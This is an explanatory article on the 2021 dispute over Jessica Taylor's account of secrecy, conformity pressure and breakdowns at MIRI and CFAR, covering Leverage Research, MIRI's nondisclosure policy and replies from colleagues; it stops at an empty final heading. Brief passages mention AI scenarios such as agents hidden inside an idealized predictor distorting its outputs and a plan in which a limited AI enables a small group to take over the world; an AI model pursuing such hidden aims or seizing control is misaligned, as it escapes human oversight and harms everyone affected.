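# The 2021 accounts of harm at MIRI and CFAR, and the dispute over its causes

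## MIRI, CFAR and the people around them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) are small nonprofits in Berkeley, California. MIRI works on the risks of AI systems more capable than humans, and CFAR runs workshops on clearer thinking. In October 2021 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, published an essay about secrecy, pressure to conform and mental breakdowns in and around both organizations. She wrote that she had had a psychotic episode, and that at least three other people in the same social circle had spent time in psychiatric institutions. In the long argument about the causes that followed, some readers blamed the organizations' culture. Others blamed people outside the staff, above all the friends of Michael Vassar, as well as drugs and fringe mental practices.

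### The two organizations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, originally to speed up the development of AI. He later came to fear that a machine much more intelligent than people would be very hard to give the right goals, and that a mistake could end in human extinction, so the institute began working on that danger instead. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2016) described its work as "foundational research in mathematics and computer science". Much of this work was called agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would think and choose. One problem was how a program with limited computing time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed an answer in 2016 that they called logical induction. It treats the probabilities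 as market prices and sets them so that no trader with limited computing power can exploit them for unlimited profit.

MIRI's small research team grew from three to six people during 2015, according to its *2016 in review* (2017). Nate Soares, who became executive director that year, announced Taylor's hiring in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares*. Taylor had just finished a master's degree at Stanford. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she recalls turning down a better-paid research job at Google because AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, seemed more important. Within a year she was leading a new research program on alignment for systems built with machine learning, and MIRI expected to spend about half its research time on it. By September 2016 MIRI had seven technical researchers and a yearly budget of about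 $1.75 million.

MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reports income of $5.8 million for 2017, two and a half times that of 2016, with about 42 percent of it in cryptocurrency. Spending stayed just under $2.1 million. That year MIRI also reduced its effort on Taylor's program, which it had come to find less tractable than its other work. The researchers on that program left for other projects, "on good terms" in MIRI's words.

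CFAR offered both paid and free training. Anna Salamon, a co-founder, was on its senior staff throughout the period. At its main workshops, which cost about $4,000, participants learned to notice common errors of judgment, form better habits and make decisions more deliberately. CFAR (2017) counted 167 new alumni in 2016 and 275 in 2017, when it ran a major program more than once every three weeks on average. Its staff was small, about the size of MIRI's. In *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, a discussion thread from 2021, a former employee listed six people who worked at CFAR full time in October 2015, when the employee and a new executive director, Pete Michaud, arrived. Four of the six had left by October 2018.

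CFAR studied reasoning by watching what people did with new thinking tools, while MIRI started from mathematical models of agents. When MIRI researchers joined CFAR staff for a workshop of several days in November 2017, CFAR's curriculum director, Duncan Sabien, noticed that the two groups shared a problem. MIRI was asking how far to constrain a machine that knows more than its makers and disagrees with them, and CFAR was asking when people should keep a commitment they made to themselves before they knew better.

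Their purposes also moved closer together. In December 2016 Salamon announced that CFAR would concentrate on AI safety, and CFAR said it hoped to teach, among others, students in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. CFAR had already been finding staff for MIRI. In 2015 it ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, published by the large charitable funder Open Philanthropy, credits with recruiting researchers. Open Philanthropy granted CFAR $1,035,000 over two years in 2016, even though it judged CFAR's management and operations to be below its usual standard. It asked for better accounts, regular reports to the board and published measures of impact. It also gave MIRI $500,000 that year despite "strong reservations" about the research. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute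 General Support 2017* (2017) records a further grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years.

### A community without clear edges

Both organizations grew out of the rationalist community, a loose network of people who met through LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, and through the Sequences, his series of essays on reasoning. Many had moved to Berkeley and lived in group houses. In May 2017 someone registered a website for competitions between these houses, and *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* names CFAR as the apparent organizer. CFAR also held a yearly alumni reunion and lent out a community space for LessWrong events run by others.

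Work and friendship overlapped heavily in and around MIRI and CFAR. Andrew Critch, a cofounder of CFAR, became a research fellow at MIRI in 2015 (*September 2015 Newsletter*). From 2018 the organizations jointly ran AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of recruiting and training workshops that took up about a third of CFAR's staff time. CFAR (2019) said the workshop staff were mostly current and former employees of the two organizations. Taylor met many of her friends through LessWrong, MIRI and the community around them. Another person, who had worked for both organizations without being core staff at either, described in 2021 close friendships with about half the people CFAR employed between mid-2017 and mid-2020.

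This overlap makes responsibility hard to assign. A person could attend CFAR events for years, live with its staff and take advice from MIRI's researchers without ever being employed by either organization. Taylor concedes that some of the people who broke down had never been employees, and that it was harder to tell who belonged to CFAR than it would be for a group whose members all lived and worked together.

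Three people who held no post at MIRI or CFAR in 2017 are important to the dispute. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists Michael Vassar as president of MIRI's predecessor from 2009 to 2012. He remained a well-known talker and critic in the community, and Taylor was collaborating with him during part of the period she describes. Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes a widely read blog, *Slate Star Codex*, later *Astral Codex Ten*. His comments on Taylor's essay turned much of the discussion toward Vassar. Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate, came to the Bay Area to join the rationalists and effective altruists. She attended CFAR programs, then broke with MIRI and CFAR and accused both of corruption. Prosecutors have since charged several of her associates in connection with killings.

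### What psychosis is

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses contact with reality. It can involve hallucinations, such as voices that nobody else hears, delusions, which are false beliefs that evidence does not shift, or thinking so disordered that others cannot follow it. Doctors consider it a symptom, and it can be caused by schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, severe depression, drugs and some physical illnesses. An episode may last days or many months. First episodes come most often between the late teens and the early thirties.

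Family history is among the strongest known risk factors for schizophrenia. About one person in a hundred develops the condition at some point in life, compared with roughly one in ten people who have a parent or sibling with it. Heavy cannabis use, stimulants such as amphetamine, and severe or prolonged stress raise the risk of psychosis. Psychedelics can set off an episode in vulnerable people, and several nights without sleep can cause hallucinations even in someone with no psychiatric history. Psychiatrists commonly think of a breakdown as the combined result of vulnerability, which is partly inherited, and strain. The more vulnerable a person is, the less strain it may take to cause a breakdown, though enough strains together may cause one even in a person with little vulnerability.

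The factors are very difficult to separate in any one person. A frightening job can ruin sleep, and lack of sleep can make the job seem more frightening. The early phase of psychosis often brings insomnia, suspicion and conflict with colleagues, so what looks like a cause may be a first symptom. Studies of large groups can show that a drug or a stressor raises the rate of psychosis, but they cannot show whether a particular person would have become ill without the drug or the employer. The content of a delusion is also a poor guide to its cause. People build delusions out of the ideas around them, so an AI researcher may come to believe that her thoughts will destroy the world whether or not her work made her ill. Taylor mentions psychedelic use, days of lost sleep and fear of the people around her in connection with her episode of October 2017.

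### Zoe Curzi's account of Leverage Research

Taylor wrote in response to someone else's story about Leverage Research, a separate group founded in 2011 by the philosopher Geoff Anders. Its members at first lived and worked in shared houses, in Brooklyn and then in Oakland. They hoped to improve the world by figuring out how minds work and then changing their own. One of their methods was debugging, a conversation in which one person helps another find and change the causes of unwanted thoughts or behavior. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, posted anonymously in 2021, reports that the group's stated plan included gaining power over US or global government, and that members believed no other organization had any real chance of saving the world. The original organization dissolved in 2019.

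On 13 October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage Research, published *My Experience with Leverage Research*. She described lasting symptoms of trauma and wrote that it had taken her years to trust her own judgment again. She said members had come to fear that other people could plant harmful, even demonic, mental processes in them, and that one member had told her Anders was the best philosopher who had ever lived. According to Curzi, people who left had informally agreed not to speak badly of the organization, and she had stayed silent for so long partly because she feared the response.

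LessWrong readers mostly believed Curzi's account. In the thread *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, a commenter who had spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 found much of it true and the rest consistent with what he had seen. He scored organizations he had visited by how much they distorted a person's sense of reality, giving Leverage about nine and MIRI, CFAR and the others no more than seven. These scores were only his impressions, and his stay at Leverage ended years before the worst events. Another commenter wanted more direct evidence of what Anders himself had done, since Curzi's supervisor might have used his name to frighten her. A group of effective altruists sent Curzi $15,000 and set aside $85,000 for others who came forward. They meant the money to offset the burden of speaking out, and left it to others to assess the harm.

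Leverage's leadership also responded, offering to pay for therapy that former members had needed and naming four people, including Salamon, to whom anyone who distrusted Leverage could bring an account. An internal inquiry later identified three to five people, out of roughly 45, who had extremely negative experiences. A commenter in the same thread found that count plausible but thought the inquiry's report gave too little weight to the fact that people with largely negative experiences had refused to talk to the investigators. Apart from Curzi, almost nobody who had been badly hurt at Leverage took part in the public discussion.

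The writer Aella, who had lived with Curzi for the four months before the post appeared, wrote that established rationalist groups had "excellent norms" that prevented such things. She thought trouble typically came when a strong leader, an isolated splinter group and new norms combined. Taylor thought this "definitely false". Curzi's example and the welcome it received made it easier for Taylor to write about MIRI and CFAR, and she published her own essay the same month.

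### Main events, 2015 to 2026

- August 2015: Taylor joins MIRI.
- 3 December 2016: Salamon announces CFAR's new focus on AI safety.
- Early 2017: MIRI begins to withhold many of its research results.
- 2017: Taylor leaves MIRI.
- October 2017: Taylor has a psychotic episode.
- 2018: MIRI and CFAR begin joint workshops for programmers.
- 2019: The original Leverage organization dissolves.
- 2019: Police arrest LaSota and other protesters at a CFAR event.
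- 13 October 2021: Curzi publishes her account of Leverage.
- October 2021: Taylor publishes *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*.
- 18 December 2021: Taylor publishes a second account, *Occupational Infohazards*.
- 2022: Alexander revises his view of the causes.
- November 2022: A violent confrontation between a landlord in Vallejo, California, and associates of LaSota leaves one of the associates dead.
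- December 2022: Killing of the parents of another associate, in Pennsylvania.
- January 2025: Killings of the Vallejo landlord and, three days later, of a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont, where an associate of LaSota also dies.
- April 2026: LessWrong users debate a post with new accusations against Vassar.
- June 2026: Prosecutors charge the daughter of the Pennsylvania couple with their murder.
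- September 2026: The Vermont case has its first court hearing in more than a year.

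## Secrecy and expectations of early AI at MIRI, 2017 to 2020

Taylor published her memories of MIRI more than four years after she left. MIRI's own updates from 2017 to 2020 predate the dispute, so MIRI did not write them to win it. But their intended readers were donors and possible recruits, so MIRI had reason to present itself well.

### Shorter timelines and the first closed projects

By the spring of 2017, while Taylor still worked at MIRI, its senior staff had come to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as humans, would probably arrive sooner than they had expected. Estimates of when it will arrive are called AI timelines. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) cites the growing money and talent in the field and the success of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In a few months, AlphaGo went from being unable to beat the weakest professionals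 to dominating the strongest, using fairly general methods. MIRI took this as a sign that fewer conceptual breakthroughs remained than it had assumed.

The change of view was moderate. MIRI's researchers did not agree on a date, and collectively they still assigned "medium-to-high probability" to nobody having built AGI by, for example, 2035.

In the same update, MIRI announced that it would explore some new lines of research and keep them private until at least late 2017. It did not want to help anyone build AGI sooner, since that would leave less time for work on safety. It also wanted to spare its researchers having to weigh the dangers of each new result. MIRI had done private research before, but now planned to do more.

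Some of Taylor's work in those months was public. She and two colleagues were studying Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. The worry was that some of those programs might contain agents with their own aims, and that these agents could distort the predictions. MIRI later listed one of her posts among the discussions that had led it to take up this kind of problem seriously.

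MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced that Taylor and another researcher, Patrick LaVictoire, had left and that four others had joined. Taylor writes in *Occupational Infohazards* that she left in June. She was at MIRI when it began closing off more of its research, but left 17 months before it announced a general policy.

By the end of 2017, secrecy was also part of MIRI's view of how humanity might survive. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) described what the organization considered the likeliest route to a good outcome. A single responsible project would get far enough ahead in AGI to have time to work on safety, and would then use its system for a few limited tasks that ended the immediate danger. The project would need, among other things, "strong opsec, research closure", meaning good operational security and keeping results internal. MIRI believed that no existing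 project met all the conditions, and described its own part as research that it hoped to share with leading developers.

### The announcement of November 2018

In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that most of MIRI's research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Several colleagues helped him write the announcement.

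The policy applied mainly to the projects begun in 2017, whose technical details MIRI did not intend to publish any time soon, though Soares described their general aim. Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a system's internal numbers until it performs well. The finished system may work without anyone understanding how. MIRI was looking for a different way to build capable systems, so that they would be understandable from the start, and was writing software to test its ideas. Soares called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", which meant learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He wrote that mathematicians had once been confused like this about infinity, and he thought AI researchers were still confused about what it means to aim a powerful system at a goal.

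One reason for secrecy was that the work might speed up dangerous AI. Soares explained the risk with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error can be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, and Soares thought that MIRI should spread ideas of this kind as widely as possible. Probability theory, however, was central to discovering methods that can tell a picture of a cat from a picture of a dog, though it cannot do so by itself. Soares thought it was very hard to know in advance which kind of idea MIRI had found and that finding out could take years, so he favored caution and possibly very long delays in sharing its ideas.

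This argument is stronger if AGI is far away. Soares pointed out that if existing methods were about to produce AGI, MIRI's theoretical work would hardly have time to influence them. He reported "significant uncertainty and disagreement about timelines inside MIRI" and did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was close. But he also wrote that "haste is essential", and urgency was another reason for the policy, because researchers could work faster if they did not have to explain themselves to outsiders.

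Soares wrote at length about freedom of thought. Many researchers, himself included, had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose possible dangers they had not yet considered. MIRI had tried retreats and designated rooms where everyone knew that nothing said would leave the group without a long approval process. Researchers reported thinking more freely and having wider-ranging discussions there. Soares gave no figures, and people who like a new arrangement may overrate how much it helps their work, but the reports show that some staff found secrecy a relief. Under the new policy they could share an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether it was safe to publish, whereas Taylor later recalled a rule against asking colleagues what they were working on.

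Soares also doubted that outsiders would lose much. He compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered many electrical and magnetic effects that James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in a few equations, and he thought most scientists could wait for the equations. People who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it did the research, so he concluded that they were not getting much from his explanations.

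MIRI expected the costs to be substantial:

- It would be harder to attract new researchers and to judge how good they were.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's results.
- MIRI would get fewer ideas and less criticism from outside.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping research private would take effort and have "social costs".

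Soares hoped to reduce the first drawback and was not very worried about the second. He expected most of the others to remain in full. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, but it now had more money and less interest in outreach. On balance, he expected research to go significantly faster.

He did not say what the social costs might be or discuss whether secrecy could strain staff. In the section for recruits, he wrote that MIRI valued weekends, vacations and avoiding burnout, but warned that working on global risks was unlikely to be relaxing. The announcement is good evidence of MIRI's rules and the reasons its leaders gave for them, but poor evidence of how junior researchers felt about those rules. It also doesn't show whether the rules made anyone ill. Taylor later argued that secrecy had helped make her ill.

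MIRI was already cautious about releasing research before it adopted the policy. The announcement quotes Salamon, who was on MIRI's board and was president of CFAR, as saying that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it in 2016, though the result involved no practical engineering. She strongly supported the purpose of MIRI's work and meant this as an example of how odd the work could look to someone who did not understand that purpose.

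### Taylor's criticism in 2019

Taylor criticized short timelines and the secrecy around them more than two years before she wrote about her own experience. In a 2019 LessWrong essay, she called short timelines a scam. She argued that people in and around AI were under pressure to say that AGI was near, and that many non-experts, including technology executives and rationalists, had been duped into believing it. She did not use "scam" to mean only conscious fraud. In the discussion that followed, she compared the situation to a pyramid scheme, which works the same way whether or not the person running it knows what he is doing.

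Taylor did not think the technical arguments for early AGI had merit, and wrote that if she had, she would have published something very different or nothing at all. She also disagreed with the case for discretion, because she thought the public would be better off knowing more about AI strategy.

Scott Alexander, among those who disagreed, objected to calling honest but unconsciously biased reasoning a scam. He thought someone could write an equally convincing essay about the pressures to say that AGI was far away. Other readers agreed that those pressures existed, since researchers who had lived through earlier funding collapses feared hype. Taylor replied that such pressures could be studied too, but that she had written about the ones favoring short timelines because they were having large effects.

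A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, defended some secrecy. If a researcher expects AGI soon because two existing technologies would fit together well, explaining this in public may lead someone to combine them. Another reader suggested, as a compromise, that researchers publish their estimates and say how much of their reasoning they were withholding. Outsiders would then know what the researchers believed, but not whether they had good grounds for it. A third reader pointed out that someone who thinks a subject is too dangerous to discuss may also be unable to explain why, so everyone else has to decide whether to trust that person.

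The forecasts of rapid progress have held up better than Taylor's skepticism. Six years later, one participant in the discussion admitted to having badly underestimated AI's practical effects and wrote that the enthusiasts of 2019 had been right that AI was underrated. This does not refute Taylor's point about incentives, because people can have bad reasons for saying that AI will come soon and still be correct. But it does mean that MIRI's sense of urgency cannot be dismissed as a group delusion.

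The essay matters to the later dispute mainly because of its date. Taylor held these views about timelines and secrecy well before Curzi's account appeared, so she did not invent them in 2021 to fit that account. But she wrote the essay about two years after her psychotic episode, and it cannot show how much of this she already believed while she worked at MIRI.

### The 2020 update

In 2018 Soares wrote of the new projects that "none of us expect this research to die soon". A year later MIRI still spoke of steady progress, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020) conceded that progress had been limited. Soares wrote there that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the team had carried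 it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong.

Time pressure contributed to the decision. Soares thought the work was moving too slowly given when he expected AGI, and that it was better to give up and look for something with a real chance. MIRI had no replacement ready, and was considering whether to house several approaches, commit to an entirely new one or carry some of the old ideas forward. Some of the project's staff left, some tried to rescue it and others began new experiments. MIRI announced in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was scaling the work back. By then it was a much larger operation than the one Taylor had left. It spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, about three and a half times its 2017 spending.

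Most of MIRI's other research was also closed by default, and MIRI cautioned that its published work was not representative of all its research. Outsiders therefore could not examine the failed project to judge which of Soares's three explanations was right. They also could not tell whether secrecy had sped up the work, as he had expected, or had kept out criticism that might have exposed its problems earlier.

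The update gives some information about how staff felt, though it comes from management. During the pandemic, many researchers had moved into shared houses in fairly rural places, where they lived and worked together. MIRI reported that they had found "surprisingly large benefits" in this, such as coordinating faster and changing direction more often when an idea was not working. MIRI was considering leaving Berkeley for good, partly because of housing costs and aspects of the local culture. The researchers who liked the arrangement had joined or stayed at MIRI under the secrecy policy, so they may have been the people the policy suited best.

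### An applicant's view from outside

In June 2022 a software developer published *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next*. She had applied from Russia in February 2020 and taken a multiple-choice test. MIRI rejected her, but its recruiter, Buck Shlegeris, sent her a list of tasks that could still impress him. She completed one, a set of exercises in the proof-checking language Lean. Two months later he told her that the pandemic had disrupted hiring and that MIRI would contact her when it resumed. According to her, it never did. In an earlier post, *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work*, she described applying again after hearing that Shlegeris had left, and receiving an automatic reply in his name with a link to the same test.

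She came to believe that MIRI had stopped needing programmers by early 2020 and was using the pandemic as an excuse. The 2020 update gives this some support, since the project MIRI had wanted programmers for was failing. But a former employee who had handled some of MIRI's correspondence replied to her post with a simpler explanation. MIRI kept a record of applications, but as far as he knew nobody checked how long people had been waiting, and some never got an answer.

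Most of her complaint is therefore about poor administration, but secrecy contributed because it left her little else to judge MIRI by. She wrote that because MIRI was not publishing its research, a talented newcomer would have to rely on a website that was sometimes years out of date and on stories other people told online. She had wondered whether MIRI was trying to keep outsiders away. Her experience is close to the first of the drawbacks that Soares had predicted.

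Her distrust also came from meta-honesty, a norm Yudkowsky had proposed under which people may lie in extreme circumstances but should be truthful about when they would do so. She found it "creepy" that an organization would need such rules, and doubted that an employee would dare to ask a superior about them. Other readers thought the norm had nothing to do with unanswered emails.

She never worked at MIRI, and she already knew about the dispute when she wrote. Her list of what a newcomer could find online included the story of a researcher, apparently Taylor, who had been afraid of her employers. It also included two favorable reviews by employees and a friend's defense of MIRI's researchers. She warned that people with bad experiences might be more likely to write about them.

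## Jessica Taylor's account of October 2021 and MIRI's replies

In her essay, Taylor went through Curzi's account of Leverage Research point by point and described what had been similar or different around MIRI and CFAR. She wrote that Curzi's account helped her remember. It also largely determined which subjects she covered. In places, Taylor moves within a few sentences from something she experienced at MIRI to something she heard from a friend, and then to a conclusion she reached years later, so the claims do not all deserve the same trust.

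*My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* opens with what Taylor had liked. She found the conversations unusually interesting and the research fun for a time, and she considered some of it the best she had done. When she arrived in 2015, people already worried that MIRI was a cult, because it taught that the future of the world depended on a small number of people, many of them at MIRI. This did not bother her then, because she thought that an unusual belief could still be reasonable and that small groups had sometimes mattered a great deal in history.

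Taylor still thought in 2021 that "cult" was the wrong accusation, because calling one group a cult made its problems look more exceptional than they were. She argued that ordinary companies often damage their employees' mental health too, citing people she knew who had worked in business and *Moral Mazes*, a study of corporate managers.

Two people who had worked with her at MIRI wrote the most informative replies. Soares thought she was "truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalls them". He was sad that her time at MIRI had ended badly and praised some of her research, including quantilizers, a design for AI systems that choose at random among their better options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. But he believed he recognized several of the conversations she described and felt misunderstood or misrepresented. He corrected one example and declined to go through the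 rest. He also worried that criticism from a former employer would discourage other people from speaking.

For the remaining points, Soares endorsed a longer comment by the user orthonormal, a colleague from Taylor's years at MIRI, and said it more or less matched his own recollections. He wrote in the first person and did not present his reply as an official MIRI statement.

### Secrecy inside MIRI

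Taylor's most specific claim about secrecy comes from her own experience. She wrote that as the leadership came to expect AI sooner, many researchers moved to secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. MIRI told her and others not even to ask one another what they were working on. Instead, they were supposed to discuss their projects with an executive, who could connect people doing similar work.

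The ban on asking had some logic, because if researchers with ordinary projects answered freely and one colleague refused, the others could infer that a secret project existed. One participant in the discussion objected that hiding this protected almost nothing of value, since knowing that a colleague has a secret doesn't help anyone build AI. MIRI could have let people say they had a secret project without describing it. Another reader thought secrecy between colleagues was "nuts", because MIRI's staff were the people most likely to understand the danger of a risky idea and handle it carefully.

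orthonormal remembered a milder arrangement. Soares and Yudkowsky had told the team that some things might have to stay secret, and MIRI applied "basic levels" of secrecy to work that might help someone build AGI. orthonormal did not recall ever hearing that a colleague's work was off limits, at least in broad outline, but allowed that this memory might be faulty.

Both recollections can be right, because a researcher who obeys a rule against asking may still learn roughly what others are doing, and a manager may state a rule to only some people. orthonormal also admitted to sometimes being coy about whether there was anything to hide, which has the same purpose as the rule, and hoped that this had not contributed to Taylor's impression. Soares did not mention the rule, so his general endorsement of orthonormal's comment does little to settle whether the rule existed in the form Taylor described.

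They also differed over the motive for the secrecy. Taylor connected it with shorter timelines, while orthonormal thought the leaders worried more about the race between two AI companies, DeepMind and OpenAI, in which either would immediately use any new advance.

Taylor also wrote that she had wanted to publish a blog post estimating when AI would be developed, but that people she did not name discouraged her. They argued that a real conversation about the subject among rationalists would make AI come sooner, which would be more dangerous. She later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous it was. She thought the restriction was hard to criticize because people who may not discuss the limits on speech cannot object to them publicly.

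Taylor gave less evidence about formal agreements. Nobody pressed her to sign a nondisclosure agreement. She wrote that MIRI had pressured people to sign one years earlier, during a legal dispute, but she did not describe its terms or say how she knew about it. A CFAR employee who defended both organizations replied that neither had required staff to promise not to speak badly of it. The two statements could both be true, because an agreement connected with a legal dispute might not have included such a promise.

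Taylor said that executives also discouraged her from revealing things that would harm the "brand" of MIRI and CFAR. She added that much of the discussion at the time about possible corruption in effective altruist and rationalist organizations never reached the internet because people feared bad publicity. Many employers expect similar discretion. Taylor gave no example of a fact that an executive had asked her to hide, so this claim is difficult to test.

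She then linked these restrictions to her illness. For over a year, she wrote, her surroundings had encouraged her to seriously consider that an action as simple as writing a blog post about AI forecasts could destroy the world. She asked whether it was any surprise that she came to believe she could destroy everything "through subtle mental movements that manipulate people".

This explains the content of the delusion better than it explains why she became ill. The dates also fit only loosely, because Taylor left within months of MIRI closing off more of its research. "Over a year" must therefore include either the milder caution of 2016 or the months after her departure.

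### Pressure to agree with the leaders

Taylor remembered the change in timelines spreading from person to person. At a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, California, in early 2017, another attendee told her that a "short timelines bug" was going around. She had heard that a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 15 years. Someone else told her that his estimates had only ever gotten shorter, so he had decided to make the whole change at once.

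A reasonable argument for that decision is that people who can predict which way new evidence will move an estimate should move it now, because otherwise the estimate ignores something they already expect to learn. But the argument fails if the pressure comes from friends who are all changing their minds together, since the trend then reflects their influence on one another and is weak evidence about AI. Taylor suspected something like this, but the remarks she quotes show only that people were talking about timelines a great deal.

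Taylor disagreed with MIRI's leaders about when AGI was likely and how much to keep secret. In her account, people made "quite a lot of effort" to convince her that AGI was coming soon and that she endangered the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. orthonormal confirmed much of this, saying that Yudkowsky and Soares had moved sharply toward shorter timelines, that other researchers had followed, and that people had repeatedly tried to persuade Taylor and others.

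orthonormal saw nothing sinister in it. The leaders sincerely believed that time was short, and a team that may have little time does better if all its members at least take the possibility seriously. orthonormal had held a middle position throughout, and would have been surprised neither by AGI arriving soon nor by its failing to arrive. That was already enough reason to worry, orthonormal wrote. So the persuasion happened, and what remains in dispute is how hard it was to say no. orthonormal's comment does not mention any penalty for holding the middle view, but Taylor was further from the leaders' position and may have faced more pressure.

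Someone told Taylor that if she doubted short timelines, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at "meta-rationality", roughly the skill of judging one's own and other people's reasoning. The remark turns a disagreement about evidence into a claim about rank. If two people disagree after hearing the same arguments, at least one has weighed them badly, and a junior researcher who holds her ground seems to be saying that the famous one has. But a person can be right about one question without being the better thinker in general, and the two may have different evidence.

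Taylor identified the speaker only as "someone in the community". She later added in a note that Yudkowsky would firmly reject this way of settling a question, and that it is strongly at odds with the kind of thinking taught in his essays. The remark is therefore poor evidence about MIRI's management, though it is better evidence of how some people around MIRI treated Yudkowsky's opinions.

The exchange that readers found most striking followed Vassar's comments on the strengths and weaknesses of various people's thinking, including that of leaders at MIRI and CFAR. Taylor writes that Anna Salamon afterwards said Vassar was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Downvoting a comment on a forum such as LessWrong lowers its score, so the phrase means something like privately lowering one's opinion of Yudkowsky.

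Taylor understood Salamon at the time to think this was bad because the community would no longer agree on who its leaders were. Without one agreed leader in their heads telling them what to do, people would suffer from akrasia, the failure to do what one has decided to do. Taylor and some friends found this "culty". It reminded her of the psychologist Julian Jaynes's theory that people in the Bronze Age heard their gods' commands as voices.

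Years later, Salamon gave Taylor a different explanation, which Taylor included in the essay. Salamon said she had been concerned about bias, because Vassar was prompting people to lower their opinion of Yudkowsky and never to raise it. Taylor answered that, from what Salamon had said at the time, her main concern had seemed to be coordination around a common leader. The two versions differ on whether Salamon, a senior figure, wanted staff to defer or to judge fairly. Both rest on memories of one conversation from about four years earlier, and Taylor reported both. They agree that Salamon objected to Vassar's influence on how a MIRI colleague regarded Yudkowsky.

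Taylor also wrote that MIRI probably would not have hired her if she had been someone who trusted her own judgment against "organizational mind control". She offered no evidence about how MIRI chose people. By her own account, she kept disagreeing with the leadership about its most important belief, which counts somewhat against the idea.

### Plans to save the world

Taylor wrote that MIRI, like Leverage, had a plan to save the world. She recalled that Soares frequently said averting the danger from AI required a plan that made the entire future go well. He said that to find one, a person should start from a world without the danger and work backward to the present.

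Her example began with a "genie", an AI that performs a narrow task and does not take charge of the future. The genie designs nanotechnology, machinery built at the scale of molecules, which makes it possible to emulate a person's mind on a computer. A small group that included the emulated person could then take over the world.

Soares objected to her wording. He would have called it "my current best concrete idea", and he was not very confident in it. He had written at the time that plans cannot be true or false, and that a person can benefit from having a concrete plan without expecting it to work. He also urged all teams working toward AGI to think about how their technology could end the period of acute danger, so the idea was not especially about MIRI. Taylor had perhaps heard "we" as MIRI when he meant humanity. He recalled trying to clear this up with her, maybe without success.

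Taylor thanked him and linked his correction from the essay. She replied that she had offered the emulation scenario as one example of such a plan and that she had not meant to say the small group had to be MIRI.

The correction makes MIRI's leadership look less grandiose, but much of Taylor's point still holds. Neither of them denies that the head of MIRI talked with staff about how a limited AI could be used to end the danger. The meaning of "we" also matters, because a young researcher would feel more pressure if she thought the task fell to MIRI, and so was part of her own job, than if she thought it fell to humanity as a whole. If Taylor misheard, she would still have felt the greater pressure.

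Soares wrote that his conversations with Taylor in the period before she left had regularly gone wrong in this way. That weakens her reports as evidence of what other people meant, though they are still good evidence of what she understood. He gave one example that outsiders could check, a tweet in which Yudkowsky said that anyone who actually knew how neural networks were solving their important problems would "never stop screaming". Taylor took this to mean the knowledge would be very upsetting. Soares thought she had misconstrued it, and another reader explained it as a joke about how unreliable these systems are. Taylor still could not see what else the tweet could mean. Her reading is close to the literal words, and the disagreement is about how seriously to take them.

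One reader drew a different lesson from the tweet, arguing that an organization that campaigns about a danger has reason to make the problem sound very hard, while researchers need to be free to discover that it is easier than they thought. The reader added that an employee whose leader talks about screaming might hesitate to bring good news. Someone else disputed that MIRI was a campaigning organization, saying that it purely did research and had said almost nothing in public for four years.

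Taylor and orthonormal agreed that MIRI thought itself special. Taylor recalled people saying that MIRI could succeed despite its size because it was "actually trying" and others were not. She also recalled several people saying that without Yudkowsky there would have been no real chance of saving the world. orthonormal considered MIRI's view natural, since anyone who believed that another group was just as capable of making AI safe should join that group.

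Staff used to joke about a researcher's "bus factor", the amount by which the chances of success would fall if a bus hit that person. Yudkowsky's was usually considered the highest, but orthonormal remembered that the combined bus factor of a couple of other researchers was higher. The joke suggests that staff ranked one another by their importance to the fate of the world, and that they did not consider Yudkowsky irreplaceable.

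Taylor did not object to such beliefs in themselves, since people who try something very hard may have to think they are unusual, and she believed her own current work was rare and important. She complained that, as a side effect, a group can become insular, learn too little from outsiders, and push its members to attempt, or pretend to attempt, things beyond their abilities. She saw this in herself when she kept noticing ways other people were not sufficient to solve the alignment problem and concluded that solving it was "uniquely my job". She does not write that anyone at MIRI told her so.

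### Fear of reprisal and of seeming crazy

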